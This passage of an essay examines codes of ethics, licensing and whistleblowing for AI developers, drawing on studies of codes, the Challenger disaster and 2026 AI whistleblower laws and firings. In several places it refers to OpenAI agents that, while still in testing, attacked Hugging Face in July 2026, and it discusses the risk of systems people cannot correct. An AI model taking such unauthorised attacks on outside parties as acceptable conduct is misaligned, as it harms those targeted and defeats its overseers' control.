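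- Where a system becomes part of society's infrastructure and no standard of care exists, they have a duty to see that one is developed.

The provision on machine learning offers reassessment during use as an alternative to holding a system back, so it would not necessarily stop a dangerous AI project. Reassessment during use is a form of trial and error, which helps only if people can survive and correct the errors. The provision is also about deployment, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. Another provision of the code makes the public good a consideration at every stage, including research and testing, but it is much less specific.

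Paula Boddington, a philosopher then at Oxford, saw a deeper difficulty while doing the groundwork for a code of ethics for AI research. Davey (2017), in *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington*, reports her view that codes work in medicine and engineering because professionals understand and control their tools. An engineer whose building collapses cannot excuse herself by saying she didn't know it would fall, because her profession expects her to calculate that. But the developers of a system that learns from data can often say honestly that they could not have anticipated its mistake. Boddington's partial remedy is transparency, meaning that developers who cannot guarantee control should at least tell people what they know, what they do not know and what the risks are.

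The project received money from a grant programme for AI safety research, but Davey's account covers only near-term harms, such as biased predictions of reoffending, car accidents and missed tumours, and does not mention long-term risks such as extinction. Boddington's argument about control applies even more strongly to those risks, since a system that people cannot correct is the extreme case of a tool its makers do not control. Her remedy, disclosure, would be less useful against them. A patient who hears that a diagnostic program is unreliable can ask for a human doctor, but nobody can opt out of a risk to everyone. Disclosure would give people a reason to object to a project that posed such a risk, but no way to stop it.

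### Whether codes change conduct

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. The researchers asked each person to imagine a new job as lead developer at a fictional company. About half learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then read 11 short cases, mostly adapted from questions on a programmers' forum, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

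The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the 11 cases, among students or professionals. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have written such software, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics and 21 of the 56 who had not.

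The experiment is good evidence that a page of principles does not greatly change people's answers, but it could easily have missed a modest effect. In the case about a responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two actions, compared with 59 per cent of the others. Chance could produce a gap of that size, and the experiment would have needed over 200 professionals in each group to detect it reliably. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code adds to such a general statement. It also measured what people said they would do, rather than what they did. A code may also help someone who already wants to refuse an order, because she can show it to her manager, and a questionnaire about a fictional employer cannot measure that effect.

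McNamara and colleagues did find one difference, between students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal and those who did not. None of the 19 who mentioned it said they would write the cheating software, while about a quarter of the others said they would. The researchers had not randomly assigned students to know the story, so those who follow such news may be more scrupulous. But if the story made the difference, teachers would do better to tell students about disasters than to hand them a list of principles, which is how Harris's course began.

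More studies have examined companies' own codes, with equally mixed results. Kaptein and Schwartz, in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), reviewed 79 empirical studies. Of these, 35 per cent found codes effective, 16 per cent found a weak positive relationship, 33 per cent found no significant relationship and 14 per cent had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm.

Part of the disagreement comes from the studies' methods. In 61 per cent of the studies, researchers asked people what they thought happened in practice. One such study compared 465 American workers whose employers had a code with 301 whose employers had none. It found a positive effect, but companies that write codes may have been more ethical to begin with. Only five studies were laboratory experiments. In one, 165 business students made a series of marketing decisions about whether to pay a kickback,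 and those who had received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour acted more ethically. That suggests people respond to what they think the boss wants, which may not be the same as responding to a code.

The percentages also give equal weight to studies ranging from 17 questionnaires to 10,000. *The Ethics of Codes of Ethics*, an Australian National University thesis, adds that many of the primary studies are of poor quality and that there are few meta-analyses, which pool results statistically.

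One such meta-analysis helps to explain the pattern. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) summarises it as finding that the mere existence of a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that a code has an effect only where the organisation builds it into its culture and actively enforces it. The ACM experiment fits this finding, since the participants read a text that nobody was going to enforce. The finding gives little reason to expect much from a code that a company publishes but does nothing to embed or enforce, though it does not prove that enforcement causes good conduct, because managers who enforce a code probably also encourage honesty in other ways.

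### What 40 AI developers do when they are unsure

Developers' own accounts suggest that codes play little part in their daily work. For *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (2024), Griffin, Green and Welie interviewed 40 developers from around the world between February and October 2022. When asked about the previous five years, 27 of the 37 who answered said they had been unsure of the ethical thing to do while working with data or a model. The researchers also asked where developers had gone, or would go, for help.

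| Source of help | Developers who named it |
|---|---|
| Colleagues or team members | 15 |
| A manager, or escalation through management | 11 |
| Nowhere to go | 9 |
| Friends and family | 5 |
| Internal or external experts | 4 |
| Mentors | 3 |
| Social media | 3 |
| The community that the system affects | 1 |
| A code of ethics | 0 |

Other developers knew what to do but could not do it. Four described this kind of distress, and three of them left the team or the company because of it. One of the four had worked on a model that set credit limits for people with no credit history, and saw that it lent much less to women than to men. The developer's boss replied, "it is what it is."

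Training had not prepared them well. Eleven had no ethics training. Sixteen had received some at work, but it covered only research integrity or compliance with rules on data security and privacy. Twelve had studied ethics at university, one of them in a course devoted to it. All 38 who answered the question thought developers should have some exposure to ethics, but many disliked the idea of "training" and preferred to have experts join in their daily work. Griffin and colleagues recommend including practical ethical questions in every module of a computing degree, and cite studies in which this approach had some success.

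Developers who agree to talk about ethics for 45 minutes are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the share of all developers who would consult a code is unlikely to be higher than the share in this sample. The interviews ended just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and only three of the 40 interviewees were primarily researchers. The interviews are therefore better evidence about people who build credit models and robots than about the staff of the companies now developing the most capable systems.

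### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for AI, many of which resembled the classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that this agreement was less reassuring than it looked. In his view, principles helped doctors because medicine already had four things that AI development lacked: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history, proven ways to turn principles into practice, and accountability. Each comparison looks somewhat different in 2026.

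A doctor owes her first loyalty to the patient. Her fiduciary duties, which legally require her to put the patient's interests first, support that loyalty against pressure from the hospital. AI developers have no one in the patient's position. Their employers' main duties are to shareholders, and the people a system affects may have no relationship with the company. Anthropic and OpenAI are partial exceptions because they are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. However, this duty is weaker than a duty to put the patient first, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

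The lack of a common aim also matters less for the gravest risks than for the ones Mittelstadt had in mind. An insurer and its customers can have opposed interests in a pricing model, but nobody at an AI company gains from human extinction. Developers and the public disagree instead about how likely such a disaster is, and how much risk is acceptable in return for new medicines or higher profits. Sharing an aim makes these questions easier to discuss but does not settle them.

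Doctors learned partly from scandals what their profession must never do again. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the experiments of Nazi doctors, and American research rules of the 1970s followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich: AI Developers Need a Code of Responsible Conduct* (2022), the political philosopher Rob Reich suggested testing whether a field has such norms by whether people who break them lose standing among their colleagues. Journals and conferences shut out a scientist who had edited the genes of human embryos, but Reich doubted that anyone could name an AI scientist who had lost standing because of a model they built.

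AI developers have had more to learn from since 2022, including the attack on Hugging Face. But medicine's example shows that such lessons can spread slowly. The Tuskegee study continued until 1972, 25 years after the Nuremberg Code. AI changes every few months, so a profession that needs a scandal and then a generation to establish a norm would be too slow.

Medical boards, ethics committees and hospital policies turned principles into practice by building up precedents case by case. In 2019 the equivalent methods for AI existed mostly in universities. Developers now have more of them, including the IEEE 7000 standard and the European Commission's guidance on ethics by design, but Mittelstadt's objection was that AI lacked "proven" methods. Bhalla and colleagues admitted in 2025 that nobody had tested their own framework in industry. Mittelstadt also worried that words such as "fairness"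 hide political disagreements that surface only when someone has to write a specification. This is less of a problem for human control over an AI agent, because people with opposite politics can agree on whether a named employee managed to stop every copy of the agent in a drill, even if they disagree about who should have the power to order a shutdown.

Accountability has changed the most. A doctor can lose her licence, and a patient can sue her for malpractice. The ACM can expel a member who violates its code, but programmers don't need to be members to work, so an expelled member can carry on programming. Mittelstadt noted in 2019 that no unified regulatory framework for AI existed. The European Union adopted one in 2024, the AI Act, which imposes duties on companies that supply high-risk systems or the most capable general models. It does not license individual developers, so someone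 whose carelessness causes an accident at one company can still go to work at another. Investigation is weaker too, since the outside researchers who looked into the attack on Hugging Face had too little time and access to establish its cause.

AI development has gained some legal accountability and a few early lessons since 2019, but it still has no equivalent of medicine's duty to the patient. Most of the new obligations fall on companies, which leaves open what an individual developer can do when her company tells her to build something she thinks is wrong.

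### The developer's social dilemma

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) argues that ethics guidelines fail because they leave developers to risk their jobs by objecting to work they consider unethical. Society would do best if every developer refused such work, but a developer who refuses alone suffers for it and changes nothing. Developers approach the three researchers at conferences to ask whether they should take that risk. In a typical case, a hiring tool turns out to discriminate against minorities, a fix would make it perform worse, and managers may respond to an objection with indifference or a threat to replace the developer.

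To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a job is worth 10 to each developer, and a harmful system would do 4 worth of harm to each of them as members of the public. One willing developer is enough to build the system. If all the others refuse, the employer will pay that person a bonus of 6. If everyone refuses, the employer has to drop the project and keep its staff. The table shows the result for one developer.

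| | All the others build it | All the others refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She builds it | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 |
| She refuses | 0 − 4 = −4 | 10 |

If she refuses alone, she loses her job, a replacement finishes the system, and she suffers the harm anyway. If the others refuse, she can collect the bonus by building. Building leaves her better off in both cases, and the same is true of every other developer, so they all build and get 6 each instead of the 10 each they would have had if they had all refused.

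The bonus changes what remedy is needed. Without it, a developer who did the work while the others refused would get 6 instead of 10, so she would refuse too if she trusted them to. A code could create that trust by making it known that nobody in the profession does such work. With the bonus, each developer gains by doing the work even when she trusts the others to refuse, so the profession also needs a penalty.

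Even when the possible harm is enormous, some developers may accept the bonus because people judge the danger differently. Suppose each developer would lose 1,000 if the harm occurred. Someone who thinks it certain will turn down the bonus if everyone else refuses. Someone who puts the probability at 0.1 per cent expects a loss of only 1 and will accept the bonus of 6. Because one willing developer is enough, the person least worried about the danger decides for everybody. Competition can create the same problem among companies, as Strümke and colleagues also observe.

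### What a mandatory licence would change

Strümke and colleagues want a single AI profession with a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium-risk or high-risk systems. National organisations would keep registers of developers and write the code of ethics, and a developer who did unethical work could lose the licence. The law would require the licence but leave the code to the profession, which can revise it faster than a parliament can pass a statute. An employer would gain little by dismissing someone who refused to violate the code, because any licensed replacement would have to refuse too.

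In the example, suppose that losing the licence would leave a developer 50 worse off. If everyone else refuses to build the system, she gains 2 by building it, so a 4 per cent chance of losing the licence cancels the gain. If everyone else builds it, refusing leaves her 10 worse off, so the chance would have to exceed 20 per cent to make her better off refusing. A professional body that revoked the licence for one violation in ten could therefore preserve a norm of refusal that developers already followed, but could not establish one when everybody was building the system. This is an argument for introducing a licence before a harmful practice becomes normal.

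A licence protects developers who refuse to work on a project only if the profession's code clearly forbids that project. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal in many countries, so a licensing board could probably agree to forbid a discriminatory hiring tool. The profession has not reached a judgement on loss of control, however, and a board would have much more trouble agreeing about a large training run that some members considered an existential risk and others considered routine. Without a rule against the run, an employer could replace a developer who refused to take part with another licensed developer.

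An employer may also hire someone outside the system, for example in a country that doesn't require a licence, or use an AI agent instead. If an agent can write the code that a developer refuses to write, her refusal does little to hinder the company, however many colleagues join her. The proposal dates from 2021, when this was hardly a practical concern. It would now have to cover whoever assigns the work to the agent.

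Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that professional codes may have less effect than they believe, that medicine's system is not foolproof, and that laws on companies are also necessary. They argue that regulation alone is not enough, because it tends to arrive late and companies look for loopholes. This is plausible, though the evidence on codes supports the enforcement in their proposal more than it supports the code itself.

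### Whether there is a competence to license

A licence normally certifies that its holder can do something, such as calculate whether a beam will hold. For AI, there is no agreement even on who would take the licensing examination. Development teams include statisticians, programmers, linguists and physicians, some of whom already belong to another profession. Strümke and colleagues quote an analysis that describes "a perfect definitional storm", in which AI, profession and professional ethics all lack settled definitions.

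The United States has already tried licensing software engineers, with little success. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the licensing examinations for American engineers, introduced one in software engineering in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, and the council dropped it in 2019. Most programmers did not need the licence for their work, so the low numbers are weak evidence of how a compulsory examination would fare. But the episode suggests that the profession Strümke and colleagues want would not form without legislation.

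The more serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to find out what aims an AI system has acquired, so no examination could test for that skill. A licence might then mislead the public, who would reasonably assume that a licensed developer knew how to keep the system under control. Boddington's point about codes also applies to licences.

This objection is strong against a licence meant to certify control over advanced AI, but weaker against a more modest one. In the nineteenth century, states licensed doctors even though many of their treatments did not work. Examiners could test developers on procedures that people already understand, such as isolating a system during a test, keeping records it cannot alter, reporting incidents and restoring an earlier version. Developers could also learn to recognise the limits of their competence. The NSPE and ACM codes both forbid professionals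 to take on work they are not competent to do, although the ACM code allows a client to proceed after hearing about the gap. If a project requires control over a system's aims and nobody can provide it, an honest professional would have to say so in writing.

Licensing also would not have to cover everyone on a team. Under the NSPE code, one engineer may coordinate an entire project and sign for it, provided that qualified engineers sign the parts they prepared. Mittelstadt suggests starting with licences only for developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. For advanced AI, a government could combine the two ideas and require a licensed person's signature before a company starts its largest training runs or gives an agent access to outside networks. The law would then have to define which decisions need a signature, but not who counts as an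 "AI developer". However, the company could easily put pressure on the signatory, since she would be a single employee with the power to block an expensive launch.

Another option is to license companies or systems instead of people. In September 2025 the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying a system. Officials can examine a system more easily than thousands of careers, and a company cannot replace a regulator who refuses to approve its system. But a bill of this kind does little for an employee who notices a fault the evaluators missed.

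### Ethics for organisations

Mittelstadt supports licences for high-risk work, but he also thinks that professional ethics misdirects attention. If the debate is about unethical individuals, nobody has to question a company's business model or whether it should be building the product at all. He therefore calls for an ethics of AI businesses and organisations. By contrast, the note accompanying the NSPE code says that the code applies to engineers as "real persons" because real persons set the policies of businesses.

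Large AI projects fit Mittelstadt's view better. Griffin and colleagues describe the "problem of many hands", in which dozens or hundreds of developers each do something morally trivial but the combined effect is serious. In the earlier example of an agent that changes code much faster than people can review it, every reviewer could be diligent, licensed and well trained, and the company would still miss most individual harmful changes. Only someone who controls the budget could hire more reviewers or slow the agent down. The fault lies in how the company has arranged the work, which is the kind of fault the Veterans Health Administration's hospital teams look for.

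A weakness of organisational ethics is that the company judges itself. The developers in Griffin and colleagues' study named incentives that favour profit and reputation as the most common barrier to their ethical development, and the managers who would run an ethics programme face the same incentives. In the interview with Stanford HAI, Reich argues that one company's good code does not stop bad practice at another, so he wants industry-wide norms and outside auditors.

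Licensing individuals and placing duties on organisations can each make up for some of the other's faults. A company can give the person who signs off on a system the staff, records and time to inspect it properly, which a licence cannot. The risk of losing her licence gives her a reason not to sign without inspecting it. This works only if the company cannot dismiss her for refusing to sign, or keep asking other people until one agrees. A regulator could require the company to report every refusal, so that the next person asked to sign would know that a colleague had refused and why.

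## Refusal, dissent and whistleblowing

An employee who refuses to sign off on a system withdraws her own work, but her employer can ask someone else to sign. She can also object internally and explain her reasons to the people who decide. She can resign, which ends her part in the project but also her access to information about it, and a confidentiality agreement may still bind her. Or she can tell outsiders. People often combine these responses, for example by resigning and then publishing a warning.

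A whistleblower is a member of an organisation who discloses serious wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. An entry on whistleblowing in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes between reporting inside the organisation, to a supervisory authority, and to the public through the media. Going public raises the most ethical questions. It breaks a confidence, it can hurt innocent colleagues, and a whistleblower who turns out to be mistaken cannot take it back.

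### When disclosure is permissible and when it is a duty

The American business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a page from an engineering ethics course, lists his five conditions. On De George's account, disclosure is permissible when three of them hold:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
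2. The employee has reported the threat and her objection to her immediate superior, and has concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
3. She has exhausted the other internal procedures, or as many of them as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.

Disclosure becomes obligatory when two more hold as well:

4. She has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the threat.
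5. She has good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* words the evidence condition more strictly, requiring documented evidence of a "serious and likely danger". It also objects that De George takes for granted the courage that his guidelines require.

Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that justifying whistleblowing by the harm it prevents is inconsistent with what is known about actual whistleblowers. They usually suffer badly for speaking out, although morality seldom requires anyone to sacrifice so much to rescue strangers. Many reveal lies or fraud that would not have injured anybody. They also rarely prevent the harm, so a duty that depends on prevention would hardly ever apply.

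Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. An employee must disclose what she has learned through her work if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily, believes it is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and believes her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. On this theory, a whistleblower has helped to create the danger she reports, which explains why she can have a stronger duty than a passer-by who notices it. Davis does not require her to show that disclosure would work.

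### The night before the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. After a launch in January 1985, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C), he found soot showing that hot gas had got past the first ring in a joint. Cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to close a gap. That July he wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, warning that a failure could kill people. The company set up a team to work on the seals but gave it little support.

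On the evening of 27 January 1986, the engineers expected the seals to be at about 29°F (−2°C) when Challenger launched the next morning. Boisjoly and his colleagues argued for a delay on a conference call with NASA officials, and Lund at first backed them. After the officials objected strongly, Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so his superior in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

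Boisjoly had told almost everyone he could reach, but the NASA officials with the final say over the launch never heard of the dispute. The evidence he could show was also weak. The engineers could not calculate how likely a failure was, and one of the flights with damaged seals had taken off in warm weather. They had no chart that included the undamaged flights. The presidential commission on the accident later made the full comparison. All four flights with seals at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because the commission could choose the dividing line after seeing the data. Still, the records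 contained evidence that might have convinced an impartial observer, and nobody had put it together in time.

By De George's test, Boisjoly was permitted to go to outsiders that night, since the danger was grave and his superiors had overruled him. It is much harder to argue that he was obligated to, because his evidence had just failed to persuade a room of specialists, and he had about half a day to find a journalist or senior official who would believe him and could stop the launch.

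Davis's theory gives a less certain answer. Boisjoly later testified that he had never denied management's right to decide after hearing its engineers. If he thought his managers were making a terrible mistake in good faith, he did not believe they were doing wrong, and the theory did not require him to speak. If he thought they were knowingly risking the lives of astronauts who knew nothing of the dispute, he had a duty to disclose because he worked on the seals himself, even if he expected nobody to listen.

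After the accident, Boisjoly gave the commission his memos and testified against the wishes of his company, Thiokol. Davis counts this as whistleblowing that De George's theory cannot explain, because the testimony came too late to prevent the deaths. Defenders of De George can reply that it might protect later crews. Davis has a simpler explanation, which is that Boisjoly would have helped Thiokol give a misleading account if he had stayed silent. Thiokol kept him away from the redesign of the joint, and he soon went on sick leave and did not return. The company also moved McDonald aside, but he led the redesign after members of Congress objected.

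### A small chance of catastrophe

Suppose an employee at an AI company thinks its next large training run has a 1 per cent chance of producing a system that people cannot correct and that kills everyone. She has told her manager, the safety team and the board. They have listened carefully but disagree.

Read literally, De George's first condition is not met, because the would-be whistleblower does not think the system *will* do serious harm, and a 1 per cent danger is not "likely". On this reading she may not go public, however bad the outcome would be. That can't be right, because a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, more than almost any harm that whistleblowers have reported. De George's defenders would do better to let a serious *risk* of harm satisfy the condition, which would make disclosure permissible.

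The evidence condition is the main obstacle to a duty. She can't prove that the run will go wrong, and convincing proof may not exist until it does. But she may be able to use documents to prove that the company skipped a safety test, failed a shutdown drill, or knew that many of its own researchers shared her estimate. An impartial observer might then conclude that the risk is too high to take in secret, without agreeing that disaster is likely. Boisjoly's evidence was similar, as it linked cold to damaged seals but could not show that this particular launch would fail.

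De George also asks whether disclosure would probably prevent the harm. If a rival is close behind, stopping one company's run may only delay the danger. The employee would have a stronger reason to speak if a regulator could halt similar runs elsewhere. As things stand, she would usually be permitted to disclose but not obliged to, much like the engineer whose decision the NSPE's review board left to his "personal conscience". A theory that makes disclosure optional when everyone's life is at stake is hard to accept.

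Under Davis's theory, she does not need to wait for proof of harm. If exposing the public to a 1 per cent chance of extinction without its knowledge is a serious wrong, the company commits it when it starts the run. Her belief that the company is doing wrong can therefore be true even if the system turns out to be harmless. But the theory gives her a duty only if the company really is doing wrong, and she and her managers disagree about whether a 1 per cent risk is wrong.

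Under Davis's theory, she might also end her duty to speak by resigning quietly, because she would no longer be contributing unless the company went on using her earlier work. The public would be no safer. An accountant at the same company might have no duty at all, even with better evidence. For catastrophic risks, De George seems right that the point of speaking is to prevent the harm, and Davis seems right that an employee may have to speak before she can prove it is coming.

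Lowering the standard of evidence also makes needless public warnings more likely. Suppose 100 employees see the same ambiguous test result, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the public must know. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes public is 1 − 0.95^100, which is over 99 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse, because when any one person can act alone, the most alarmed person decides for everyone. A needless warning may ruin colleagues' reputations or reveal details that help someone misuse the system.

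This is a good reason to require different standards of evidence for different audiences. A regulator can examine a confidential report, ask the company for its records and find that nothing is wrong, with little harm to anyone. An employee might therefore report a well-explained suspicion to a regulator but go to the press only with strong evidence, or after the regulator has failed to act. This approach works only if the regulator has the staff to assess such reports and the power to stop a project.

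### What AI employees have done

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and to whistleblower laws that covered only illegal conduct. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that spring. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

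OpenAI backed down on the equity in May, after press coverage but before the letter appeared. Its retreat is therefore evidence that one employee's refusal worked when combined with publicity, but it can't be credited to the letter. Lawmakers in Washington and California later wrote protections for AI employees that closely match the letter's complaint. The letter may well have influenced them, though other people were asking for the same thing.

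A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for slower development in late July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that over a thousand staff members of top AI companies signed it. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post by Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, a signatory, who put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading companies. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports that Wang and two colleagues claimed nearly 400 signatories worked at OpenAI.

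There were too many signatories to dismiss easily as a few malcontents. It is hard to tell from the numbers what the other 90 per cent thought, since some will have disagreed and others may have feared for their jobs. Signing was an act of dissent rather than refusal, because signatories could continue building the same systems.

In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX also called for a slowdown. The letter may have made this easier for them, but the Hugging Face attack is at least as good an explanation, and nobody can separate the effects of the two. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two bills on the testing and emergency shutdown of advanced AI. They were introduced in Congress on 21 and 23 July, before the letter came out, so the letter can't have prompted them. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender,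 2026) reported that by mid-September Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026), published the same day, described a Congress without consensus and a president still opposed to regulation.

Others resigned. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a public letter saying the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other crises. In September another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit and warned that AI could kill all humans. The attack on Hugging Face contributed to Coxon's resignation, according to KJZZ, and lawmakers took notice. Their attention is the only effect that can reasonably be traced to his resignation, since the attack itself had already alarmed them. With each resignation, Anthropic also lost an employee who took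 the danger seriously and could have kept objecting from inside.

### Which warnings the law protects

Much whistleblower law protects people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. An employee who fears an AI catastrophe may have no breach to report, because building the system may be legal. California, Congress and the European Union have approached this problem differently.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Whom it covers | Lawful but dangerous conduct |
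|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | Covered if the danger is catastrophic |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Covered if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Applies to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work | Mostly not covered |

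SB 53 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities create a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over her or the power to investigate. The law does not protect her if she gives a newspaper a secret that is dangerous but lawful. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. A programmer outside the safety team who discovers a flaw by accident may therefore have no protection.

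The Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the omission a mistake. An employee could have predicted the attack exactly and still had no claim under the catastrophic-risk provision.

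She might have had one under another law. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on a general ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, and no court has yet ruled. If the state wins, testing that looked lawful in July will turn out to have been unlawful, but an employee deciding beforehand whether to speak could hardly have counted on that.

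The federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would remove most of this guesswork. It would protect people who reveal a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if that failure is legal. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September and that it was still pending in early November. The bill would give employees six years to bring a claim but no financial reward. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

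It is uncertain whether a 1 per cent chance of extinction counts as a "substantial and specific" danger. The law protecting federal employees already uses the same phrase, and courts applying it have considered the likelihood, imminence and severity of the harm. The employee in the example has a very strong case on severity but a weak one on likelihood. She would do better to report a particular failed test than her overall estimate of the risk.

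A federal law could also take protection away. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a June 2026 draft House bill that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year override of state rules on AI development, which might have displaced parts of SB 53. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, was reworking another AI bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Any bill that this Congress does not pass before it ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

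A 2019 EU directive required all 27 member states to pass whistleblower laws by 17 December 2021. Gerdemann, in *Europe's New Whistleblowing Laws*, presents it as the most far-reaching legislation of its kind in history. Since August 2026 the directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. To be protected, an employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. She may report directly to an authority and, in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent, to the public.

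The directive covers unlawful acts and acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules, so a report of danger alone does not qualify. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring the possibility of losing control of a model would be a breach. A European employee might therefore report that her company had done so without having to show that the model was dangerous. However, the act exempts much research and testing before release, so a warning about a system still in training may not be covered.

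### Dismissals and the evidence on retaliation

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was its main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had been raising safety concerns for months and believed this was the real reason he was fired. He said the company told him only verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email, which she could still access from earlier work.

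OpenAI said in a statement to NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. No independent body has published a finding on who is right. The researchers' wish to see written reasons seems fair, but a company may have reasons that it must keep confidential.

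The case also exposes a gap in SB 53. The law does not name outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so talking to METR would probably not be protected, although raising the same concern with a manager might be. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have fired her anyway.

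In a similar dispute, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI sued in June 2026, alleging that it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* adds that his warnings were about the chatbot Grok and included concerns about discriminatory bias. These are allegations, and a handful of cases cannot show how often AI companies retaliate.

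In research on other industries, the rate of retaliation against whistleblowers varies widely depending on whom the researchers count. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person alleged that they had been fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees in 1992 and 2010. Both times, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. The fraud cases were large and public, while the surveys also included minor problems that a manager might have fixed. An employee who accuses a leading AI company of risking a catastrophe probably faces a risk closer to the higher figure.

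### Whether internal reporting reduces harm

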